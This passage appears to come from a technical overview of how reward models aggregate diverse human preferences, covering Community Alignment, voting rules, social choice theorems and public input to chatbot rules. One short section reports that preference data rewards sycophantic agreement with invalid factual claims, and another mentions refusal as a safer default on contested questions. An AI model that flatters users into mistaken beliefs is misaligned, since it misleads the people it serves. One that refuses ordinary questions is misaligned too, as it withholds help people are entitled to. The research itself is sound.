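As with ArmoRM, an attribute matters only to the extent that the two answers' scores on it differ. If the scores are equal, the attribute drops out of the formula, whatever its weight.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose both groups put a weight of 2 on warmth, but the religious group puts 2 on faith and the secular group puts −2.

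| Answers compared | Difference in warmth | Difference in faith | Religious group prefers the first | Secular group prefers the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two secular replies | 0.4 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| A secular reply and a religious one | 0.2 | −0.8 | 23% | 88% |

If a dataset contains only pairs like the one in the top row, the groups look identical. Adding more comparisons of the same kind, even a million, wouldn't separate them, and neither would recruiting more varied raters. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights when they fit a model. The estimated weight on faith would then be zero for everybody, which is the same result the model would give if people were really indifferent to faith.

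Small differences in scores cause a milder form of the same problem. In a logistic regression, the information one comparison gives about a weight is proportional to the square of the difference in scores. If the two replies in each comparison differ by 0.1 on faith instead of 0.8, estimating the weight on faith equally well takes roughly 64 times as many comparisons.

The attributes also have to vary separately. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, state this as a formal condition for their proofs. If Δ is the list of score differences for a pair of answers, they require that

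E[ΔΔᵀ] ⪰ νI, for some ν > 0

In words, the answers must sometimes differ on each attribute and on each weighted combination of attributes. Suppose that whenever one answer scored higher on faith than another, it also scored higher on length by the same amount. Adding 1 to the weight on faith and subtracting 1 from the weight on length would then leave every prediction unchanged, so we could learn only the sum of the two weights from the choices.

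### Asking for answers that differ

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently. Four answers generated this way tend to be versions of the model's most likely reply. GPT-4o, for example, began all four of its replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with "Of course!" Across the models, only 15% of such sets contained a traditional answer, and only 30% contained a survival one. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, didn't reliably help, because more varied wording doesn't necessarily express more varied values.

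Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this with a single instruction that asks one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". Since the model writes all four in one text, it can make each answer differ from the ones before it. With this instruction, GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator included an offer to talk through the task, a suggestion to try five minutes of work and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither value.

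To see whether this affects training, the team prepared three sets of candidate answers to prompts from PRISM: ordinary answers from a single Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. For each value, a GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that best expressed it, breaking ties at random. The team trained models on these choices, and the same judge compared their answers with those of the untrained model. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO beat its untrained version, where 50% means no change.

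| Value | Ordinary, one model | Ordinary, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Drawing on 21 models instead of one helped much less than asking one model for varied answers. Some win rates with ordinary samples are well above 50%, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that standard methods fail to learn these values from such samples. The new samples also did not always do better. When the team put ten example answers in the prompt instead of training the 8-billion-parameter model, its win rate for survival values was 43% with negatively correlated examples and 49% with PRISM's originals.

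Using one judge for both labelling and grading is reasonable here, because the question is whether a model can learn any consistent preference from the candidates. But the judge may have rewarded the wording of values as well as their substance. Some models adapted with the new samples produced answers that explicitly labelled their viewpoint. For example, an answer about organic food began "From a critical and nuanced perspective". The team instructed the model to leave out such phrases when generating answers for the released dataset.

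### The released dataset

In Community Alignment, 3,603 people in the same five countries made 233,319 choices, each among four answers. About two-thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. All the answers come from negatively correlated sampling, except that one of the four in the first turn of each conversation is the default.

Community Alignment told raters to rely only on their own opinion, whereas HelpSteer2 gave its raters worked examples that settled some matters of taste. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes each rater's weights easier to estimate. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

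The dataset has its own gaps. One Llama model wrote every answer. Raters marked only their favourite, so nobody can tell how they would have ranked the other three, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out. Every rater needed some English, even those who judged answers in another language, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

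The prompts that many people judged leave out some likely sources of disagreement, because the team told the language model that drafted them to avoid politics, physical health, human rights and some other subjects. Raters could raise these topics in prompts they wrote themselves, but usually nobody else judged the answers to those prompts.

### What the chosen dimensions missed

Before the main survey, the team ran a pilot study with about 200 people per country, who could describe the answers they wanted in their own words. The pilot examined four value dimensions, and the two from Inglehart and Welzel divided people most. Zhang and colleagues accept that it may have missed other dimensions. Broad dimensions also combine attitudes that the same person may not share. For example, a devout person who distrusts authority may score 0.5 on the traditional dimension, the same as someone who always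 picks the balanced answer.

The dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, but not in the chatbot survey, where all five countries had similar distributions and the variation was within them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were everyday requests, not questions about God or abortion.

Movva and colleagues used the sparse autoencoders described earlier to analyse the English part of Community Alignment without fixing the attributes first. Individual raters differed most on whether they preferred prose or a bulleted list, a formatting choice that neither value dimension covers. Lists were more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. The standard deviation of raters' weights on this feature was 0.42, about twice the next highest, 0.22.

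Community Alignment also found that the way developers generate answers determines which preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content and less in style. Asking a model for diverse values therefore makes some preferences easier to measure and others harder, so researchers interested in tone may learn more from PRISM.

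A model required to give varied answers may give some irrelevant ones. Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues concluded from examples that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. If sustainability and irrelevance nearly always appear together, we can't tell from raters' choices which one they disliked. A reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

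One solution is the kind of controlled rewriting suggested earlier for warmth and agreement. Another is to let people correct what is inferred from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that does this by stating its inferences in plain language. In experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and on films, adding people's corrections improved predictions of their later choices. The paper does not test the system on Community Alignment, but a rater could use one like it to say that an answer was off-topic.

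### Fitting weights to groups and individuals

Movva and colleagues also tested whether groups of raters in Community Alignment put different weights on the same features. The weight on cultural or spiritual reflections varied with politics, and the weight on traditional, cautious choices that respect authority varied with country. The weight on prose varied with age, education and gender. These tests show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but not that they are large. The analysis covers only English conversations, so the comparison between countries is mostly between the United States and India.

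For individuals, they adjusted only the weight on prose versus lists and kept the other weights at the population's values. With 16 conversations per person, this improved AUC, a standard measure of prediction, by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from changing one number per person. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose answers differed most in format worked better than choosing at random, as expected from the rule about squared differences.

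They restricted personal weights to formatting because adapting to someone's politics could create an echo chamber. Zhang and colleagues are similarly cautious. They say they are not recommending that models follow "any and all preferences", and describe the ability to represent a preference as an intermediate step. Their definition of survival values, for example, includes an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance. A developer may want to know how many people favour answers that reflect these values without wanting to supply them.

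Agreement with the user raises the same difficulty. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines sycophancy in the American part of Community Alignment. When users had made an invalid factual claim, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 29.3% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.2%. When they had made a contested claim about themselves, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 20.2% of pairs and less agreeable in 34.5%. A single weight on agreement would fit these opposite patterns badly. A separate weight for factual claims would fit the choices better, but it would teach the model to endorse mistakes.

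## When groups must share one set of weights

Separate weights let two groups get different answers to the same question, but some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A chatbot needs default settings for people who never change them and for new users who haven't shown their preferences yet. Refusal rules have to cover everyone because an answer can harm people other than the reader. Many people also read the same public notice or the same summary at the top of a search page. In these cases the groups have to share one set of weights, and someone has to choose how to combine their preferences.

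### The voting rule in pooled training

Pooled Bradley-Terry training already combines preferences according to a voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that pooled training ranks answers by Borda score if comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each answer any score.

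Training reaches its optimum when no change to any score would reduce the total penalty. For an answer y, setting the derivative of the penalty to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the win rate the model predicts for y, which rises with r(y). An answer with a higher Borda score therefore gets a higher reward.

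Suppose someone asks how to fast for three days, and the possible replies are a plain schedule, a schedule with a clear warning, and a refusal. Sixty percent of people prefer the replies in that order. The other 40% prefer the schedule with a warning, then the refusal, then the plain schedule.

| Reply | Wins against plain schedule | Wins against schedule with warning | Wins against refusal | Borda score |
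|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain schedule | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Schedule with warning | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Pooled training ranks the schedule with a warning first, although 60% of people prefer the plain one. The Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others hate. That seems sensible here, since nobody ranks the schedule with a warning last. Critics object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

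The result also depends on which replies people compare. Without the refusal, only the 60-40 comparison is left, and the plain schedule wins. Adding paraphrases can change the winner. If we add three paraphrases of the schedule with a warning, and people have no consistent preference among the four versions, each version's Borda score falls to 0.58 and the plain schedule wins with 0.60. This could easily happen, because language models often write several versions of the same reply. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but developers then have to define "close".

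Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in these votes. The plain schedule beats both of its rivals, so it now comes first. A step that looks like data cleaning therefore decides which group gets its first choice.

### Voters as lists of weights

A real reward model can't learn a separate score for every answer, because it also has to score answers nobody has rated. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study this situation with a model they call linear social choice. Each answer has a list of attribute scores, and each voter has a list of weights. Each voter ranks the answers by the weighted sum of their scores. The voting rule takes only these rankings as input and must return one list of weights for everybody.

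A single list of weights can't produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three answers that score 0, 1 and 2 on a single attribute. A positive weight ranks them from highest score to lowest and a negative weight reverses that order, but no weight produces any of the other four.

Ge and colleagues ask whether voting rules meet two requirements:

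- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter ranks one answer above another, so does the result.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some list of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rule returns that ranking.

When any ranking is possible, every standard voting rule satisfies the first requirement. Some also satisfy the second, but the Borda count does not. Ge and colleagues prove that standard training can violate both when the ranking has to come from a list of weights.

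The theorem covers rules that choose the weights by minimising a total penalty, Σ ℓ(score of the rejected answer − score of the preferred answer). The penalty function ℓ must fall below its value at zero somewhere, and must be either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The Bradley-Terry penalty, ln(1 + eᵗ), meets these conditions. For every such function, there are voters and answers for which the rule violates both requirements, even when given each voter's complete ranking.

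#### How the proof works

The proof starts with three answers, a, b and c, whose scores on two attributes are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two-thirds of voters rank them a, b, c, and the other third rank them c, b, a. Answer b wins half of its comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training places its total midway between the other two. The scores on the first attribute, 2, 1 and 0, are already evenly spaced, so the best-fitting weights are about 0.47 on the first attribute and 0 on the second.

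Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer. The copy that matters is c′, which scores slightly lower than c on the first attribute and slightly higher on the second. In the table's example, the majority has weights of 1 and 4, and the minority −1 and 0. Training with the near-copies included gives weights of about 0.46 and 0.01.

| Answer | Attribute scores | Majority's total | Minority's total | Trained model's total |
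|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

Every voter prefers c′ to c, but the trained model ranks c higher. This also violates majority consistency, because the majority's own weights produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. (The published proof lists a wrong set of weights for the majority, a slip that Nasipuri and colleagues point out and describe as correctable.)

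The model gets the unanimous comparison wrong because c and c′ are so similar that the mistake adds almost nothing to the penalty. The weights have to fit every comparison at once, so pairs with larger differences influence them most.

Averaging the voters' own weights would never cause this problem, because an answer with a higher total for every voter also has a higher total under the average weights. Here the average weights are 0.33 and 2.67, which put c′ ahead by 0.01. Sharing one set of weights therefore doesn't make the failure inevitable; it comes from how training infers weights from choices.

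#### How much the failure matters

The theorem proves that violations exist but not that they are common, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Large groups of raters also seldom agree unanimously. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe a more worrying case, in which the voters are not people but principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation of Pareto optimality then means that a reply can get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. Developers who train a single score on separate comparisons for each attribute could run into this problem with only two or three attributes.

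### A rule that meets both requirements

Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that satisfies both requirements, called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It builds a ranking from the top down:

1. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. This is its Copeland score.
2. Exclude any weights that would reverse a unanimous preference.
3. Find the answers that the remaining weights could rank first, and choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
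4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first choice fixed, and continue down the list.

Finally, the rule returns weights that produce this ranking. It needs the second step because, as Ge and colleagues prove, no rule of this kind can guarantee Pareto optimality if it depends only on which answer the majority prefers in each pair.

In the example, this rule returns the majority's ranking, so the minority's views on everything except c′ and c have no effect. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this is desirable. With two opposed groups, majority consistency requires the weights to switch completely when one group grows from just under to just over half of the voters. A developer might prefer a compromise that shifts gradually with the groups' sizes.

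The rule is also hard to use in practice. Developers must know the majority preference for every pair of answers and which preferences are unanimous, although they could estimate both from a sample. Applying the rule to 2,000 answers may require solving about two million small optimisation problems. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the rule returns nothing if no single list of weights respects all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each voter's ranking comes from a list of weights. The guarantees also cover only the answers that voters ranked, while a reward model mostly scores new ones.

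### Changing the model or the data

Three papers from 2026 examine whether a more flexible model or better data would help.

Hollender and Kraiczy show in the November version of their paper that training can still violate both requirements when a more flexible function, a polynomial of any fixed degree, replaces the weighted sum. Neural networks with one hidden layer can also violate Pareto optimality, whatever their width. But the counterexamples grow with the model. The one for polynomials uses 8 carefully positioned answers at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10, so these results don't show that large reward models often reverse unanimous preferences.

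Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between the compared answers point equally often in every direction and have the same length. This prevents a few large or common differences from dominating. Developers can easily rescale the differences to the same length, but covering all directions may mean collecting new comparisons. The deliberately varied answers in Community Alignment are a step toward that coverage. Even with ideal data, majority consistency can fail.

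#### Correcting individual answers

In October, Nasipuri and colleagues took a different approach, adding a small correction to each answer's score:

r(c) = θ · x_c + ε_c

Here x_c is the answer's list of attribute scores, θ is the shared list of weights and ε_c is the correction. The method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies both requirements. A solution always exists, and the size of the correction measures how far the voters' preferences are from any that one list of weights could express. If majority preferences form a loop, the method drops enough of them to break the loop but keeps all the unanimous ones.

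New answers have no correction, so a deployed model can use only the weights. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty for each preference the weights would get wrong without a correction. The team tested it on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a topic. Each trial used 500 groups, with each statement represented by 768 numbers.

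| Share of preferences that the weights reverse | New method | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Other majority preferences | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| Total | 1.39% | 17.51% |

Bradley-Terry training reversed few unanimous preferences, as expected if the theorem's counterexamples are unusual, but it reversed more than a fifth of the other majority preferences. The comparison favours the new method because it directly targets the errors that the table counts. The team also measured agreement with the same preferences it used to fit the weights. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, some of the improvement could be overfitting, so a test on new statements would be more informative.

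#### Richer features reveal more disagreement

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, June 2026) examines what happens when a reward model can distinguish more answers. In its example, two-thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. This loop, called a Condorcet cycle, can occur even when each person has a consistent ranking. Two yes-or-no features describe the answers as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

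A model that uses only the first feature gives answers 1 and 3 the same score, so it predicts an even split between them. A model that uses both features can give all three answers different scores, but no scores fit the cycle. This is because the differences between scores around any loop must add up to zero, but the observed choices require each difference to be ln 2, or about 0.69.

Dong and colleagues prove that a model's avoidable error is exactly the sum of two parts. One comes from answers the model can't distinguish, and the other from preferences that no single score can represent. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In experiments on simulated data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

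Adding features can't raise a model's lowest possible total error, because the model can always ignore them. The increases in the experiments must therefore come from limits on training or on the scores, and they aren't a reason to leave attributes out. Using fewer features can also hide a conflict without resolving it. If people's combined preferences among three answers form a cycle, a model that treats two of the answers as identical no longer represents the disagreement, but people still disagree.

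### Voting on each attribute

A company could hold a separate vote on each attribute instead of combining people's rankings of whole answers. The Ostrogorski paradox shows that the two procedures can give opposite results.

Suppose five people have to choose between two default styles, X and Y, that differ in tone, length and caution. Each person cares equally about all three attributes.

| Person | Tone | Length | Caution | Preferred style overall |
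|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

Y wins the vote on every attribute, but three of the five people prefer X overall. This happens even though nobody has contradictory preferences and everyone agrees on how the styles differ on each attribute. The results differ because X's supporters each prefer it on only two of the three attributes, while Y's supporters prefer it on all three, and a vote on whole styles ignores these margins. Y leads 9 to 6 across all fifteen preferences, so averaging the five people's weights would also favour Y.

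The paradox depends partly on how much each attribute matters to each person. If person 1 cared more about caution than about tone and length combined, they would prefer Y overall, and both procedures would choose Y. A company that holds separate votes doesn't learn how much each attribute matters to people, because the ballots record only what they want on each one.

The problem gets worse if the company can also combine X's approach to some attributes with Y's approach to others. Each style can then be written as three letters, in the order tone, length, caution. YXX beats XXX by 3 to 2 because the two differ only in tone. YYX beats YXX and YYY beats YYX, since each of these pairs also differs in only one attribute. But XXX beats YYY, as the last column of the table shows. The majority would replace X with Y one attribute at a time and then vote to go back to X. No ranking of these four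 styles agrees with the majority on every pair, so majority consistency doesn't require any particular result.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind affect every rule for combining rankings. Suppose there are at least three options, people may rank them in any order, and the rule must always produce a consistent group ranking. No rule can then satisfy all three of these conditions:

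- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count violates the second condition. In the fasting example, removing the refusal put the plain schedule ahead of the schedule with a warning, although nobody changed their mind about those two. By Arrow's theorem, switching to another voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. Developers who need a group ranking have to decide which condition to give up.

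Arrow's theorem assumes that rules use only people's rankings of the options, so it doesn't show that groups can't share a set of weights. If developers know everyone's weights on a common scale, averaging them gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and makes nobody a dictator. The order of any two answers then depends only on people's totals for those two. The difficulty is obtaining the weights and justifying the scale. The failure in linear social choice arises because one list of weights can produce only some rankings, not because of Arrow's theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply when each group gets its own answer, because the groups then don't need a common ranking.

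Some training methods also avoid the theorem by not ranking answers. Nash learning from human feedback, described in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, looks for a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. When preferences form a cycle, the mixture includes several answers. This may suit a chatbot, but the readers of a public notice all need the same text.

### Asking each person two questions

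*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows what developers could learn from just one or two comparisons per person.

One comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights. If someone compares two answers whose attribute scores differ in a random direction, the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's scores point, on average, in the direction of that person's weights. Averaging these differences over many people gives the direction of the average weights. The method treats each person's weights as a vector of length 1, so everyone has the same influence. It also needs many different questions, because a 60-40 split on a single pair doesn't show how strongly either side feels.

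But one comparison from each person can't show how much people differ. Suppose that in one population, half the people love jokes and half hate them, and nobody cares about bullet points. In another, people are split the same way over bullet points, and nobody cares about jokes. If people choose at random when they don't care, every comparison splits 50-50 in both populations. Asking each person a second question reveals the difference. In the first population, everyone who chooses the funnier answer once will choose it again, while in the second only half will.

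Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the complete mix of weights in a population. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that developers can construct pairs of answers that differ in any direction they choose. Under a slightly stronger version of the second assumption, it is enough to ask each person a single question about whether they strongly prefer one answer. Some datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference, already record the strength of preferences. But the result also assumes a very large number of respondents, and real answers may not vary freely enough to construct such pairs.

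Knowing the mix allows developers to consider inequality as well as the average. One option is to subtract a penalty from an answer's average value to people:

adjusted value = average − α · standard deviation

Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. With α at 0.5, the first is still worth 2, but the second drops to 1.5 because its standard deviation is 1. The data can't determine α, because choosing it means deciding how much average benefit people should give up for a more equal result. Developers could also choose a small set of answers so that most people like at least one of them.

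### Keeping several reward models

Developers can also postpone the choice by training several reward models on the pooled data. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a collection of reward models, each with a share of the vote. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the models' votes split in the same proportions as people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer answer 1, models with 60% of the vote should prefer it too. Unlike methods that learn weights for each person, this doesn't require knowing who made each choice.

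The collection can be small. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people into k models, the expected squared error in the vote share for any pair of answers would be at most 1/(4k). So 25 models would be enough for an error of 0.01, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues use a sampling argument to prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/error. They also show that developers can remove models with extreme views with a limited loss of accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues train one model at a time, each on the errors left by earlier ones.

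They tested this on four datasets, including HelpSteer2, using eight models built on Llama-3-8B. Two to four models were enough to match people's vote shares better than any single model that always picks one answer, and the gains levelled off at about six. That baseline is easy to beat, because when 60% of people prefer an answer, a single model that always picks it has a squared error of 0.16, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% directly. The stronger evidence for keeping several models is that they ranked new answers differently, so a language model trained on each could offer a distinct perspective.

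Even perfect calibration doesn't reveal the real groups. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50-50 in both populations, but B is nobody's first choice in the first and the first choice of half the people in the second. A collection fitted to pairs could describe either population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking people to rank larger sets of answers.

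A chatbot could use such a collection of models to show several answers, let users choose a perspective, or pick a model at random for each request. A public notice would still need one text, perhaps a consensus statement that combines the models' answers. For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views. They also warn that refusing too often makes a model less useful and that an answer that seems neutral can still frame the issue in a biased way. Developers who follow this advice need a single rule for which questions are too contested, and people may disagree about that rule too.

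## Who names the attributes: kidney allocation and public constitutions

Most of the methods described so far start with a list of attributes, and whoever edits that list can change which answer wins. Suppose a company scores answers on helpfulness and safety, with equal weights. Answer A scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.6, so A wins with an average of 0.60 to B's 0.55. The company then splits safety into "avoids harm" and "warns of risks", gives each answer its old safety score on both, and weights all three attributes equally. B now wins with an average of about 0.57 to A's 0.53, although no score has changed.

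| Attributes on the list | Total weight on safety | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, safety | 1/2 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Helpfulness, avoids harm, warns of risks | 2/3 | 0.533 | 0.567 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |

Splitting safety into two attributes changes the winner from A to B, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. The split raises safety's share of the total weight from 0.5 to 0.67, and B wins whenever that share is above 0.6. Leaving safety off the list sets its weight to zero. Editing the list therefore also sets the weights, though it can look like a minor cleanup.

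When developers estimate weights from people's choices, splitting an attribute into two near-copies doesn't give it extra weight, because the regression divides the old weight between them. But a regression can't find a weight for an attribute that isn't on the list, and many systems don't estimate weights at all. The distance formula in *Steerable Pluralism*, for instance, would count an attribute twice if the list included two near-copies of it.

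### Who should get a kidney

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two or more such patients swap donors. An algorithm picks the swaps, and a committee often decides which patients get priority. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tested a way for the public to decide instead, starting with which attributes should count.

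The first survey had 100 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant named four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the replies into categories and dropped attributes that the existing algorithm used, such as medical compatibility. The table shows the five most common remaining categories.

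| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that patients can control, such as drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three because support dropped sharply after that. But their choice of categories affected which three made the list. If they had put all health problems in one category, dependents would have come third. The survey also gave age as an example, which they acknowledge probably increased its count.

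The second survey used two values for each attribute. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission, and before their diagnosis had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

Under a Bradley-Terry model with one weight per attribute, people choosing between two patients who differ in only one respect would favour the younger patient by about 11 to 1, the lighter drinker by 8 to 1 and the patient without cancer by 3 to 1. The published table appears to list the scores against the wrong patients, so these odds assume that the scores follow the patients' numbering, which makes the arithmetic consistent. The weighted sum ranks the eight patients in the same order as a model that gives each patient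 a separate score, so adding up the attributes worked well in this simple case.

#### Using the scores to break ties

The modified algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. If several sets of swaps reach that number, it chooses the one whose patients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores to breaking ties because nobody in the survey had compared helping one patient with helping two.

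They ran 20 simulations of five years each. The algorithm matched about 62% of patient-donor pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched the highest-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked ones. The scores mainly affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient.

Replacing the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order produced almost the same matches. Including drinking as an attribute may therefore have mattered more than measuring its weight precisely. Without that attribute, a 30-year-old heavy drinker would rank the same as a 30-year-old who rarely drank.

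Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these weights for real patients. They want doctors, patients, donors and policymakers to take part in any real version. They note that the public may need expert advice on facts, such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission, but they doubt that medical training helps anyone decide how much a patient's children should count.

### Answers and attributes that change

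Freedman and colleagues showed each person each pair only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people similar questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed responses from 52 people, who each answered 60 questions per session. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and attributes rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

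People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

Some of this inconsistency is compatible with stable weights. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will change their answers more often when two options have similar totals, and they did. But Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session, and two models of the same person disagreed on about 17% of all possible comparisons. For a simulated person who followed fixed rules perfectly, the figure was 11%. Limited data explains much of the disagreement between sessions, but probably not all of it.

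People may also disagree about what an attribute should measure. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Many thought dependents should count, but some cared only whether a patient had any, and others gave priority to patients with young children. These people could all vote to put "dependents" on a list and still want it to measure different things.

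Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight can't express. Some ignored time on the waiting list until it reached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Developers could handle some of these rules by redefining the attributes, such as by replacing "years waiting" with "has waited at least five years". But they would have to do this separately for each person, since people used different thresholds.

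Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. People who list attributes before judging any cases may therefore leave out some they later use. Freedman and colleagues collected their list this way, and they could have found missing attributes by asking for proposals again after the comparisons.

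The interviews also gave some support to weighted sums. When Keswani and colleagues described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing and adding attributes was closest to their own. They could say which attributes mattered more, but not by exactly how much. Twenty interviews are enough to show that people reason in these ways, but too few to estimate how common each way is.

### Two public exercises for chatbots

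In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the process and the model they trained on those rules in *Collective Constitutional AI*. OpenAI ran a different exercise two years later and reported it in *Collective alignment* (2025).

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's exercise |
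|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they did | Proposed rules and voted on them | Ranked answers, gave reasons and wrote criteria |
| Who turned this into rules | Researchers, using the votes | Researchers and a language model, followed by internal review |
| What changed | An experimental model | The text of OpenAI's Model Spec |

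#### Voting on a constitution

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model revises and compares answers according to written principles. The list of principles, called a constitution, plays the same role as a list of attributes. Each training step uses a selection of the principles, so an idea that appears in several principles has more influence.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add a statement only after voting on 30, or on all of them if fewer were available. They submitted 1,127 statements, but only 275 remained after moderation.

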